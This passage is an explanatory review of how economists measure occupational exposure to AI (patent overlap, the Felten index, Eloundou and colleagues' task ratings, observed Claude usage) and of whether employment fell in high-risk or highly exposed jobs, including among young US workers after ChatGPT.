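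*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects questions about AI that Acemoglu posted in October, with answers by the economist Joshua Gans. Despite his low forecast, Acemoglu is quoted there calling AI "potentially very important and transformative" and asking for democratic control over its direction. He suspects that the leading models are brittle and will malfunction more often as people demand more of them. According to Gans, Acemoglu would confine them to safe uses, which Gans opposes because it would leave experiments to a few people. If governments followed Acemoglu's advice, firms would use AI for fewer of the tasks it can do, and his forecast would be more likely to come true.

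## How is exposure to today's AI measured?

Acemoglu's estimate that 20 percent of tasks are exposed comes from one of several competing measures. Each compares jobs with some evidence about AI: patents, a list of AI applications, judgements of what language models can do, or records of what people use a chatbot for. All rely on O*NET's descriptions of work, as Frey and Osborne did.

### Patents and abilities

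The economist Michael Webb measured exposure by looking for overlap between what patents describe and what workers do. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he drew 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 patents. If "detect fraud" were a common pair in AI patents, an occupation whose O*NET tasks include detecting fraud would get a higher score. Webb scored exposure to robots, ordinary software and AI separately.

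This method doesn't require anyone to judge what AI can do. However, a patent doesn't show that an invention works or that any firm would buy it, and Webb's patents predate ChatGPT. Liu et al. (2025) use a newer version, in which a program turns each patent and each task into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A task counts as exposed if its numbers are close to those of patents from the same period. Liu et al. also point out that the labour market can influence what people invent. If inventors concentrate on jobs where workers are scarce, for example, a link between patents and later job losses may have more than one cause.

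Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, started from human abilities instead of tasks. Their index, the AI Occupational Exposure score or AIOE, uses ten applications of AI, such as translation, image recognition and abstract strategy games, and the 52 abilities that O*NET rates for every occupation. To connect the two, they surveyed 2,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, with 200 people considering each application, as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports. The answers gave a number *x* for how closely application *i* relates to ability *j*. The rest is a weighted average:

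Aⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢⱼ

AIOEₖ = Σⱼ Aⱼ · Lⱼₖ · Iⱼₖ / Σⱼ Lⱼₖ · Iⱼₖ

Here Lⱼₖ and Iⱼₖ are O*NET's ratings of how prevalent and how important ability *j* is in occupation *k*. Suppose a job needs only two abilities, reading with an exposure of 6 and a steady hand with an exposure of 2. If both have equal weight, the job scores 4, and if reading has three times the weight, it scores 5. The published scores are rescaled so that the average occupation gets 0, so a score of 0 means average exposure, not zero exposure.

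Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries scored highest, and dancers, painters and fitness instructors scored near the bottom. Surgeons scored much higher than meat slaughterers, although both need steady hands, because surgeons also need to reason and solve problems. That gap is plausible, but the index measures exposure only indirectly. A surgeon's high score reflects the thinking that surgery requires and does not measure whether AI could help with an operation.

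*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) recalculated the index with language modelling as the only application. Telemarketers moved to the top, followed by college teachers of literature, languages and history. Across all occupations, though, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.979. Dropping nine of the ten applications changed the scores so little that the index probably measures how much mental work a job involves more than what any particular kind of AI can do.

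### Could a language model halve the time?

The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They rated O*NET's 19,265 tasks by whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Each task falls into one of three classes:

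- *No exposure*: the model saves less than half the time, or the quality drops.
- *Direct exposure*: a chatbot such as ChatGPT is enough to halve the time.
- *Exposure with added software*: the chatbot alone isn't enough, but somebody could build software around the model that would be.

An occupation's score is then

exposure = share of tasks exposed directly + *w* · share exposed only with added software

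where *w* is the credit given for software that may not exist yet. Take a bookkeeper with ten equally important tasks. Suppose a chatbot could halve the time for three of them, such as writing payment reminders. Four more, such as matching order forms with invoices, would require software that connects the model to the firm's accounts. Her score is 0.3 if *w* is 0, 0.5 if *w* is one half, and 0.7 if *w* is 1. The same ten judgements can therefore make her job look mostly safe or mostly exposed.

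Eloundou and colleagues published all three versions and preferred the middle one because building the software takes extra investment. The choice of version greatly changes the estimate for the whole workforce. By their human ratings, 3 percent of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed directly, and up to 49 percent had at least half exposed when all added software was counted in full. The often-quoted 19 percent comes from the middle version.

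The ratings are less reliable than the reported agreement between raters suggests. People and GPT-4, the language model that also rated the tasks, agreed on whether a task was directly exposed for 81 percent of tasks. But both put only about 15 percent of tasks in that class, so two raters choosing at random at those rates would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22, and the figures imply that GPT-4 also gave that label to roughly a third of the tasks that people had marked as directly exposed. The correlation was higher, at 0.65, for whether a model could help at all, with or without added software.

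Some of the disagreement arose because the human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and they mostly rated broad work activities without knowing which jobs these belonged to. For instance, O*NET lists carrying out financial transactions as one activity, whether a casino cashier does it at a counter or an online merchant does it by email.

### What people actually use AI for

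A task may be easy for AI in principle and still not be something people use it for. In Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory therefore proposed *observed exposure*, which combines the scores of Eloundou and colleagues with records of how people use Claude. A task gets a positive score only if it passes two tests:

1. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings put it in one of the two exposed classes.
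2. It appears at least 100 times in the sampled work-related use of Claude, which is about 0.0025 percent of the traffic.

A task that passes scores 1 if people hand it over to Claude completely and 0.5 if they only use Claude as an aid, with mixed cases in between. The occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimates of how long each takes. If three of the bookkeeper's seven exposed tasks pass, two fully automated and one with Claude as an aid, and all ten of her tasks take equally long, her observed exposure is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 10, or 0.25.

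In computer and mathematical occupations, the middle version of Eloundou and colleagues' score is 94 percent and observed exposure is 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers have 67 percent. Observed exposure is zero for 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and dishwashers. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills and passing the prescription details to pharmacies, which AI could speed up but which did not appear in the data.

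These percentages can overstate AI use in an occupation, because a task passes the second test once enough people anywhere use Claude for it, even if most workers in the occupation never do. The 75 percent for programmers therefore doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of programming. The percentages can also understate AI use, because the data cover only one company's product and omit, for example, a lawyer's use of a specialised legal service.

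Observed exposure also can't serve as an independent check on the 2023 ratings, because any task rated unexposed then gets a zero however often people use Claude for it. So far this rule has excluded only 3 percent of Claude's use, but it could exclude more as models learn to do things nobody expected in 2023.

### How far the measures agree

Two of the best-known measures rank occupations in much the same order. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared AIOE with GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues across 780 occupations and found a correlation of 0.83. Yu warns against treating the two measures as independent, since both use O*NET. They could also agree largely because both score office jobs high and physical jobs low, which is much easier than ranking office jobs against each other.

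Eloundou and colleagues had found almost no relationship between their scores and an earlier version of the Felten index. This doesn't contradict Yu's result, because they held several other measures constant, including one for routine manual work. Those measures already accounted for the difference between desk and physical jobs, so the Felten index explained little of the remaining variation in the scores.

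Measures that start from different evidence agree less. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's patent scores and Felten's. Schaal's own index correlated at 0.72 with that of Eloundou and colleagues, although he asked quite different questions, such as how much data exists for learning a task and how much of the necessary knowledge is hard to put into words. He regards this agreement as support for using AI models as raters. It suggests that the results don't depend much on the exact wording of the questions, but two sets of AI models can share the same misconceptions about a job.

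*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison. Seven freely available language models rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs, using the three classes from 2023 and a separate one for tasks that depend on images. The ratings were for a more capable system than the 2023 chatbot, one that can browse the web and use ordinary office programs. Mouchel and colleagues gave the models news and research about AI for each task and had them identify the part that takes the most time. They then varied *w* and counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

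| Credit for added software (*w*) | GPT-4's ratings from 2023 | Seven models, 2026 | Seven models, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

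On the 2023 ratings, the bottom row has more than thirteen times as many exposed workers as the top row. The choice of *w* also determines whether the new index finds more or fewer exposed workers than the old one. Mouchel and colleagues attribute most of the difference to tasks that depend on added software or on images. GPT-4 put 41 percent of tasks in this group, while the newer models put only 12 to 24 percent there. Most of the newer models rated slightly more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did.

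Mouchel and colleagues conclude that the largest difference is over how much weight to give software that nobody has built, and that data can't settle the question. They are right that the best value of this weight, *w*, depends on the purpose. Someone planning next year's retraining courses should use a lower *w* than someone thinking about the next twenty years. But the choice of *w* can't explain the whole gap. Even when *w* is 1, so that added software counts in full for everyone, the old ratings produce at least 25 million more exposed workers. The raters must therefore also disagree about what AI could do even with the right software.

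The instructions given to the models also affected the results. When the instructions left out the news, the research and the question about the most time-consuming part, the seven models' count at *w* = 0.5 was 69 million workers rather than 39 million, even though the definition of exposure was the same.

There is some reason to prefer the newer ratings. Among tasks that GPT-4 rated as exposed in 2023, its ratings were barely better than guessing at identifying which ones people now use Claude for, with an AUC of 0.54. The seven models' ratings scored between 0.64 and 0.67, which is still modest. These models are also fairly small, so their ratings may underestimate what the leading models can do.

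Two indexes can rank jobs similarly overall but differ widely on individual jobs. The version adjusted to Claude use correlates at 0.85 with the 2023 scores, yet court reporters drop from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. Either index may be good enough for comparing broad groups of workers, but a court reporter seeking career advice would get opposite answers from the two.

### From low-paid work to well-paid work

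Frey and Osborne found that badly paid jobs and jobs requiring little education were most at risk. In *What jobs are affected by AI?*, Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) noted that numerous reports, including their own, had found that better-educated and better-paid workers would mostly be fine. Scores measuring exposure to language models show the opposite pattern, and tend to be higher for jobs with better pay and higher education requirements. The table uses the middle version of Eloundou and colleagues' score and groups jobs by the preparation they require. Median pay rises from about $30,000 in the first row to over $80,000 in the last.

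| Preparation required | Average exposure | Workers in occupations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 0.06 | 0% |
| 3 to 12 months | 0.16 | 6.1% |
| 1 to 2 years | 0.26 | 10.6% |
| 2 to 4 years | 0.47 | 34.5% |
| 4 years or more | 0.43 | 26.5% |

Observed exposure follows the same pattern. Anthropic found that in the months before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47 percent more on average than those with zero exposure, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group. The reversal began before ChatGPT, since highly skilled work was already more exposed on both Webb's measure, which uses AI patents, and the original AIOE.

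Part of the explanation is that the technology is different. Frey and Osborne considered robots as well as software, and they expected originality and social skill to protect people from automation. Language models can't do physical work, but they can write, program and summarise. Eloundou and colleagues found that jobs are more exposed when writing and programming are important to them, and less exposed when science and critical thinking are. The last finding describes the models of early 2023 and would probably be different today.

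The definition also changed. Frey and Osborne scored automation risk, while the newer measures score exposure, so a lawyer can score low on the first and high on the second. The new scores therefore don't show that lawyers are now more likely than cashiers to lose their jobs.

The newer measures agree with Frey and Osborne's on some jobs and disagree on others. Paralegals scored 0.94 in 2013 and still score high. Accountants, whom the Oxford workshop had labelled automatable, rank eighth on the original AIOE, and GPT-4 rated all of their tasks as exposed if added software counts in full. Clerical jobs such as bookkeeping also look vulnerable on both kinds of measure, but dishwashers went from automatable to an observed exposure of zero. With other measures held constant, moving from 0 to 1 on Frey and Osborne's scale is associated with a drop of only about 0.04 in Eloundou and colleagues'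 human-rated exposure.

A language-model score of zero, like the dishwasher's, does not rule out exposure to robots. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) compares a new robot index with older measures across 332 occupations. The new index correlates strongly with two other robot indices, at 0.79 and 0.77, and negatively with language-model scores. A job with a low language-model score is therefore more likely than average to be exposed to robots.

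### Replacing workers or helping them

Most of these scores don't distinguish between AI that replaces a worker and AI that helps one, which is their largest gap. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, call the first "automative" exposure and the second "augmentative". Felten and colleagues deliberately left open whether AI would replace workers or help them. In their example, telemarketing gets the same score whether telemarketers read out a language model's suggestions during calls or lose their jobs to a bot that makes the calls alone.

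The half-time rule adds to the problem because it counts a task in full whether AI makes it twice as fast or does it alone, while a task that becomes 40 percent faster does not count at all. Eloundou and colleagues admit that they chose the threshold partly because it was easy for raters to understand.

Observed exposure partly separates the two by giving half weight to use as an aid. But no evidence favours one half over any other weight, and how people work with a chatbot doesn't determine what their employer does next. If AI halves the time ten bookkeepers spend on invoices, it saves as much labour as a program that takes over the invoices of five of them. Whether the firm then dismisses anyone depends on costs and demand, as in Acemoglu's task model.

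An average also doesn't show which tasks are left. Suppose half of a bookkeeper's work is exposed, so the job scores 0.5. If that half is data entry, the harder problems remain and the job may require more skill. If that half is resolving difficult discrepancies, people with less training could do the rest, possibly for less pay. Schaal cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson for this distinction and suggests ranking each occupation's tasks by the expertise they require, which none of the exposure scores described here does.

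## Did employment fall in the jobs that Frey and Osborne rated at high risk?

US employment in the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated at high risk grew overall, by about 7 percent between 2013 and 2018. This contradicts the popular reading of their paper, that nearly half of all jobs were about to disappear. But it isn't a fair test of what they wrote, because they didn't forecast employment levels and gave no date more specific than "perhaps a decade or two".

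Relative growth is a fairer test. If the scores are a good guide to what machines can do, and machines affect jobs, employment should grow more slowly in high-scoring occupations than in low-scoring ones. The scores should also predict employment growth better than the older method of sorting work into routine and non-routine tasks, since Frey and Osborne wrote that existing frameworks "seem inadequate" for technology that goes beyond routine work.

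### Five years of US employment

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with employment growth in 701 US occupations from 2013 to 2018, giving larger occupations more weight. The line that fitted best was roughly

growth in percent = 13.0 − 6.6 × probability of automation

An occupation with a probability of 0 therefore grew by 13 percent on average, and one with a probability of 1 by 6.4 percent. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, so higher scores do predict slower growth, but the scores account for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth between occupations. The line predicts job gains even for bookkeeping clerks, who scored 0.98. When Coelli and Borland split the occupations at the 0.7 cut-off, those above it grew by 7.4 percent and the rest by 10.9 percent, a difference that could well be due to chance.

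The scores did worse on the second comparison. When Coelli and Borland controlled for whether work was routine or non-routine, and manual or mental, the 6.6-point difference shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The four categories alone explained 8.2 percent of the variation, and adding the scores raised this to 8.4 percent. Over the longer period from 2010 to 2018, the relation changed sign, but that estimate was also not statistically significant.

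The table shows where the scores went right and wrong.

| Kind of work | Share of jobs Frey and Osborne rated high risk | Employment growth, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine mental (managers, professionals, technicians) | 12% | 12.1% |
| Routine mental (office and sales work) | 81% | 1.4% |
| Routine manual (production, machine operation) | 61% | 11.1% |
| Non-routine manual (cleaning, food, personal services) | 49% | 12.2% |

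Frey and Osborne were right about office and sales work, where employment hardly grew. But they also rated about half of the non-routine manual jobs and most of the routine manual ones at high risk, and both groups grew about as fast as managers and professionals. The older theory was also wrong about routine manual work, where it predicted that computers would replace workers. It still fits this period better than Frey and Osborne's scores because it singles out office work more sharply.

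Frey and Osborne's theory may have been more accurate than their scores for manual work. They had called perception and manipulation a bottleneck to automation, yet their model gave higher probabilities of automation to jobs that needed more of these abilities. Coelli and Borland found that employment in the third of jobs rated lowest for these abilities grew 6.3 percentage points less than in the middle third, as the theory would predict. But employment in the top third didn't grow faster than in the middle, so Coelli and Borland consider this evidence inconclusive.

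The remaining 2.7-point difference in the American test is imprecise, and the data are compatible with anything from a slowdown of about 8 points to a gain of about 3. Coelli and Borland therefore found no sign that the scores add anything to the older categories, but they did not rule it out. The period studied also ended in 2018, when ordinary office software was still spreading and much of the technology Frey and Osborne had in mind was barely in use. This gave an advantage to a measure designed for the older technology.

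In *Behind those headlines*, an article for general readers, Coelli and Borland (2019) stress that they didn't test whether Frey and Osborne's study had forecast correctly. But they single out personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with everyday tasks. Frey and Osborne rated the occupation at high risk, yet the number of aides rose from 1.14 million in 2013 to over 2 million in 2018. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), home health and personal care aides together are now the largest occupation in the country, with 4.3 million jobs. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the Bureau expects another 847,300 jobs by 2035.

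An ageing population explains much of this growth. But the scores were about the automation of whole jobs, and rising demand can't preserve employment in a job that has been fully automated.

### Slower growth in 21 countries

Results from other rich countries give more support to scoring jobs by risk. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises a study by Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the other half. Total employment did not grow more slowly in countries with more high-risk jobs.

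Georgieff and Milanez used the OECD's own scores, which put 14 percent of jobs at high risk, so their study tests Frey and Osborne's estimates only indirectly, although the OECD had trained its model on the Oxford labels. The comparison also doesn't show whether the scores improve on the routine categories.

The 12-point gap is easy to overinterpret. It averages 38 broad groups of occupations, counting small groups as much as large ones. Employment grew the most among computing professionals, by 51 percent, which probably reflects demand for software more than how hard their work was to automate. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk but the second-fastest growth. At the other end, employment in a group of miscellaneous clerical workers fell by 13.5 percent, so here too office work fits the prediction best.

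Workers in risky jobs did not necessarily end up unemployed. In 2012, 74 percent of workers with little education were in the riskier half of occupations, but their employment rate kept pace with everyone else's, largely because there were fewer such workers by 2019. Riskier jobs did become somewhat less stable. For every 10 percentage points of additional risk, the average time workers had been with their employer fell by about a month over the seven years, after adjusting for age.

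### Telemarketers, truck drivers and cashiers

In *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (2022), published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that prominent writers on automation had used as examples. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than US employment as a whole. That total is a weak test of Frey and Osborne's scores, because the list includes surgeons and lawyers, whom they considered safe. The individual occupations are more useful, and the table combines Handel's figures for them with Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

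| Occupation | Probability | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 341,600 | 136,900 | −60% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 3,550,000 | 3,600,900 | +1% |
| Paralegals | 0.94 | 301,500 | 337,800 | +12% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 0.93 | 610,300 | 634,700 | +4% |
| Retail salespeople | 0.92 | 4,489,200 | 4,371,400 | −3% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 1,798,400 | 2,029,900 | +13% |
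| Lawyers | 0.035 | 759,200 | 813,900 | +7% |
| All occupations | | 150,930,000 | 162,797,000 | +8% |

Employment in four of the six high-risk occupations grew more slowly than average or shrank, but it collapsed only in telemarketing. Frey and Osborne had expected automated legal research to help lawyers and replace their assistants, yet paralegal employment grew faster than employment of lawyers up to 2019.

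Handel found no general break with earlier trends. Telemarketing employment had already fallen 37 percent between 1999 and 2009, before the recent advances in AI. Only 15 percent of occupations, with 9 percent of all jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade between 1999 and 2018. Handel contrasts this with the decline he thinks the 47 percent figure implies, but he wrongly treats that figure as a forecast of job losses.

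His tables also support Frey and Osborne's argument that the Bureau's projections lag behind technology, at least for the occupations that shrank most. The Bureau had expected telemarketing to lose 11 percent of its jobs between 2008 and 2018, but the actual loss was 51 percent. For computer programmers, the projected loss was 3 percent and the actual loss was 41 percent.

More recent counts mostly continue these trends. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 258,060 telemarketers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* and 81,580 in the same survey in May 2023, a fall of 68 percent. The Bureau expects a further decline of 22 percent between 2024 and 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The decline may also have causes other than software. Vertical IQ's industry profile *Telemarketing Bureaus* notes that Americans have put more than 258 million phone numbers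 on the national Do Not Call Registry, and that many people ignore calls from unknown numbers.

Cashier employment has also started to fall. *Disappearing Jobs* (2026), a bulletin from the trade association PIA West, reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 313,000 fewer cashiers by 2034, a drop of 10 percent. This implies a starting point of around 3.1 million cashiers, roughly half a million fewer than in 2019. About 38 percent of grocery lanes were self-checkout in 2025.

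Accountants, whom the Oxford workshop had labelled fully automatable, still held 1,449,500 jobs as employees in May 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* projects 5 percent growth between 2024 and 2034, faster than average. But public accounting firms increased their total employment by 8.8 percent between 2021 and 2025 while employing only 1.2 percent more accountants and auditors, according to CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted*. That could be an early effect of automation, or the firms could just be expanding into other kinds of business.

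The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4 percent, over the next decade, more than any other occupational group. It also projects small declines in sales and production. These declines are in the direction that Frey and Osborne's ratings suggest, but far slower than most people would expect for occupations at high risk. The projected pace is slow partly because the Bureau assumes that technology will progress in line with the past. It concedes that its methods probably won't give reasonable results if technology advances much faster.

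### What Frey and Osborne conceded after ChatGPT

Employment figures can't settle whether the workshop was right about what machines could do. Advances in machines' abilities since then are better evidence, and Frey and Osborne reviewed them in their 2023 reappraisal.

Frey and Osborne conceded the most on work that relies on social skills, writing that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be automated". They expected the jobs of telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators to disappear. They still considered work safe if it depends on meeting people in person and earning their trust, as when a doctor persuades a patient to take medicine. As a rule of thumb, the more transactional a relationship is, the easier it is to automate. Amazon, for example, assigned human account managers to leading brands and used AI for smaller contracts.

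They thought that in creative work AI might recombine old ideas into another Batman plot but not make a conceptual leap. They argued that a machine needs a goal to optimise, and nobody can specify the goal in advance when the point is to make something new. They asked what prompt Marcel Duchamp could have given an AI to produce *Fountain*, the urinal he exhibited as a sculpture.

Frey and Osborne changed their views least about manual work. A false reference from a chatbot does little damage, whereas an error by a driverless car can kill someone. They therefore expected firms to use AI first where mistakes do little harm, and to use robots mainly in places that engineers can simplify for them.

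The weakest part of the reappraisal is its technological forecast. Frey and Osborne thought that language models might already be close to their upper limit, because training data were running out and larger models cost too much. Models have improved enormously since. The distinction between recombining ideas and having original ones has also become harder to maintain, now that AI has helped to solve many long-standing open problems in mathematics. These results show that the argument about Duchamp applies to much less creative work than Frey and Osborne supposed, although they don't refute it, because a proof is a clear goal.

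They also said generative AI was not an automation technology "in its current form", because a person had to write the prompt and then select and edit the result. They compared it to the first electric streetlights. Each lamp had its own switch, so lamplighters still walked their rounds, but the work became so easy that children could do it on the way to school. Lamplighters lost their jobs when substations began to control whole networks of lights. Frey and Osborne thought AI was unlikely to reach a similar point soon, but agents that carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step seem to be the beginning of that change.

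### A wrong ranking or slow adoption?

A high-scoring occupation may keep its jobs because machines cannot do the work, because firms have not bought machines that can, or because demand has grown enough to offset the jobs lost to machines. Only the first reason would mean that the ranking was wrong.

The high-risk rating was a mistake for accountants, since their work included interviews that no machine of 2013 could conduct. It also looks like a mistake for personal care aides, even by Frey and Osborne's own standards, because aides work with their hands, face to face, in other people's homes. Cashiers are a better example of a sound judgement and slow adoption. Shops had self-checkout machines for years before the number of cashiers, which had held steady, began to decline. Even with these machines, customers do part of the work that cashiers used to do.

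Truck drivers are harder to classify. The workshop's question was about the equipment available at the time, and ten years later Frey and Osborne still described autonomous vehicles as confined to places like harbours, mines and warehouses, apart from trials of driverless taxis. A high score for driving was therefore wrong as a description of 2013, but it may yet prove right as a guess about the following decade or two, since driverless taxis have moved from trials to regular service in several American cities.

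The clearest errors are among the low scores, such as the 0.042 for application software developers. That score is a mistake about what machines can do, so it would still be wrong even if firms hired more developers than ever.

A correct ranking of jobs by risk may not show up in job counts, because technology can lower pay without reducing employment. Frey and Osborne expect generative AI to affect writers and designers much as Uber affected taxi drivers. Satellite navigation let more people do the job because drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets. Frey and colleagues found that when Uber entered a city, the number of drivers did not fall, but the hourly earnings of existing drivers dropped by about 10 percent.

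## Has AI reduced employment in the most exposed jobs since 2022?

In the United States, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen in less exposed ones. AI is a plausible cause of part of this gap, but nobody has shown how much. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and most studies find no increase in layoffs.

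### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Many of these studies use a design called *difference-in-differences*. Economists score occupations by exposure and compare how employment, job postings or layoffs changed in more and less exposed occupations after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If postings fell by 10 percent for highly exposed jobs and 4 percent for unexposed ones, the 4 percent presumably reflects the general state of the economy, so the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 6 percentage points.

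With many occupations and months, the comparison becomes a regression:

yₒₜ = αₒ + δₜ + β · (exposureₒ × afterₜ) + εₒₜ

Here *y* is the outcome for occupation *o* in month *t*, α covers lasting differences between occupations, δ covers whatever affects all occupations in a given month, and ε is the unexplained remainder. "After" is 1 from December 2022 and 0 before, so β is the change in *y* associated with exposure after ChatGPT became available.

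The design assumes that without AI, employment would have followed the same trend in occupations at every level of exposure. This is a strong assumption, because the exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, unlike most of the others. Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work may have affected the two groups differently.

Even if the assumption holds, β measures only a relative effect. If graduates who can't find office work take jobs in restaurants, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, and the gap overstates the total loss. If AI affects all occupations equally, the design can't detect the effect.

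### A 19 percent gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow a fixed set of firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

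Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper emphasised a different estimate, from a regression that compares workers within the same firm, but it proved more sensitive to how the researchers processed the data.

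The decline among workers aged 22 to 25 hardly affects total employment, because they make up less than a tenth of the sample. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

Their best evidence that AI is involved comes from records of Claude conversations, which show whether people tend to hand over an occupation's tasks or work on them with the model's help. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over. The difference was 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 1 point above age 40. Working on tasks with the model's help showed no such link with losses among the young. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

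### Other possible causes

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two studies that found hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between those two events. The review also notes that the AI models of 2022 were very limited, so they are unlikely to have caused a decline that began that year.

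Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by adding controls to their comparison of the most and least exposed fifths. The table uses a second sample of firms, which goes back to 2018.

| Control | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
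| All three | −8.0 points |

The interest-rate control may not capture how office jobs responded in 2022, because it is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods. The timing is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the gap is no longer statistically significant. This could mean that something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge found in textbooks, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

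Splitting the occupations by education gives mixed evidence. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, exposed jobs still did worse than unexposed ones, and problems specific to graduates can't explain that gap. In occupations where more than 70 percent have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made less difference, so the job market for young graduates has weakened even where AI can do relatively little.

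Firms also hired too many people during the pandemic and later had to cut back. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The fall had erased the earlier rise by late 2022, and over-hiring doesn't readily explain the further 17-point drop. The gap also changes little when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

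Economists disagree about how much of the decline remote work explains. Remote work can make young employees less valuable to firms because they learn less from colleagues. Economists using online profiles and job postings found that remote work accounts for much more of the decline than the payroll data suggest.

### A much smaller gap in national data

The payroll sample isn't nationally representative, because it has too many large firms and manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey, whose data ran to 2024 at the time. In the payroll data, young workers' employment growth from 2022 to 2024 was 13.2 points lower in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

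The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 responses may explain some of this. The decline in business services looks real, but the 19 percent figure should not be applied to young Americans in general. Some of the missing jobs may have moved to firms outside the sample.

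### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores don't show which employers use AI. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) identified adopting firms by their job ads for "GenAI integrators", people who build AI into a company's work. They used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. According to an article on the economics site ProMarket, junior employment fell sharply at the adopting firms while senior employment hardly changed, and slower hiring accounted for most of the fall.

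This comes closer to testing what AI does once a firm adopts it, but firms choose whether to adopt. A company that wants to cut costs may start using AI and stop recruiting graduates at the same time. Comparing junior with senior staff only partly solves this, since firms in trouble often freeze hiring first, which mostly affects juniors.

SIEPR cites a study with the opposite result, in which firms that bought AI services increased employment by 10 percent over the next two years. But growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, and firms that buy it may take business from competitors, as some firms that bought robots did. Neither study can therefore show what happens to total employment.

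### How hiring can fall without layoffs

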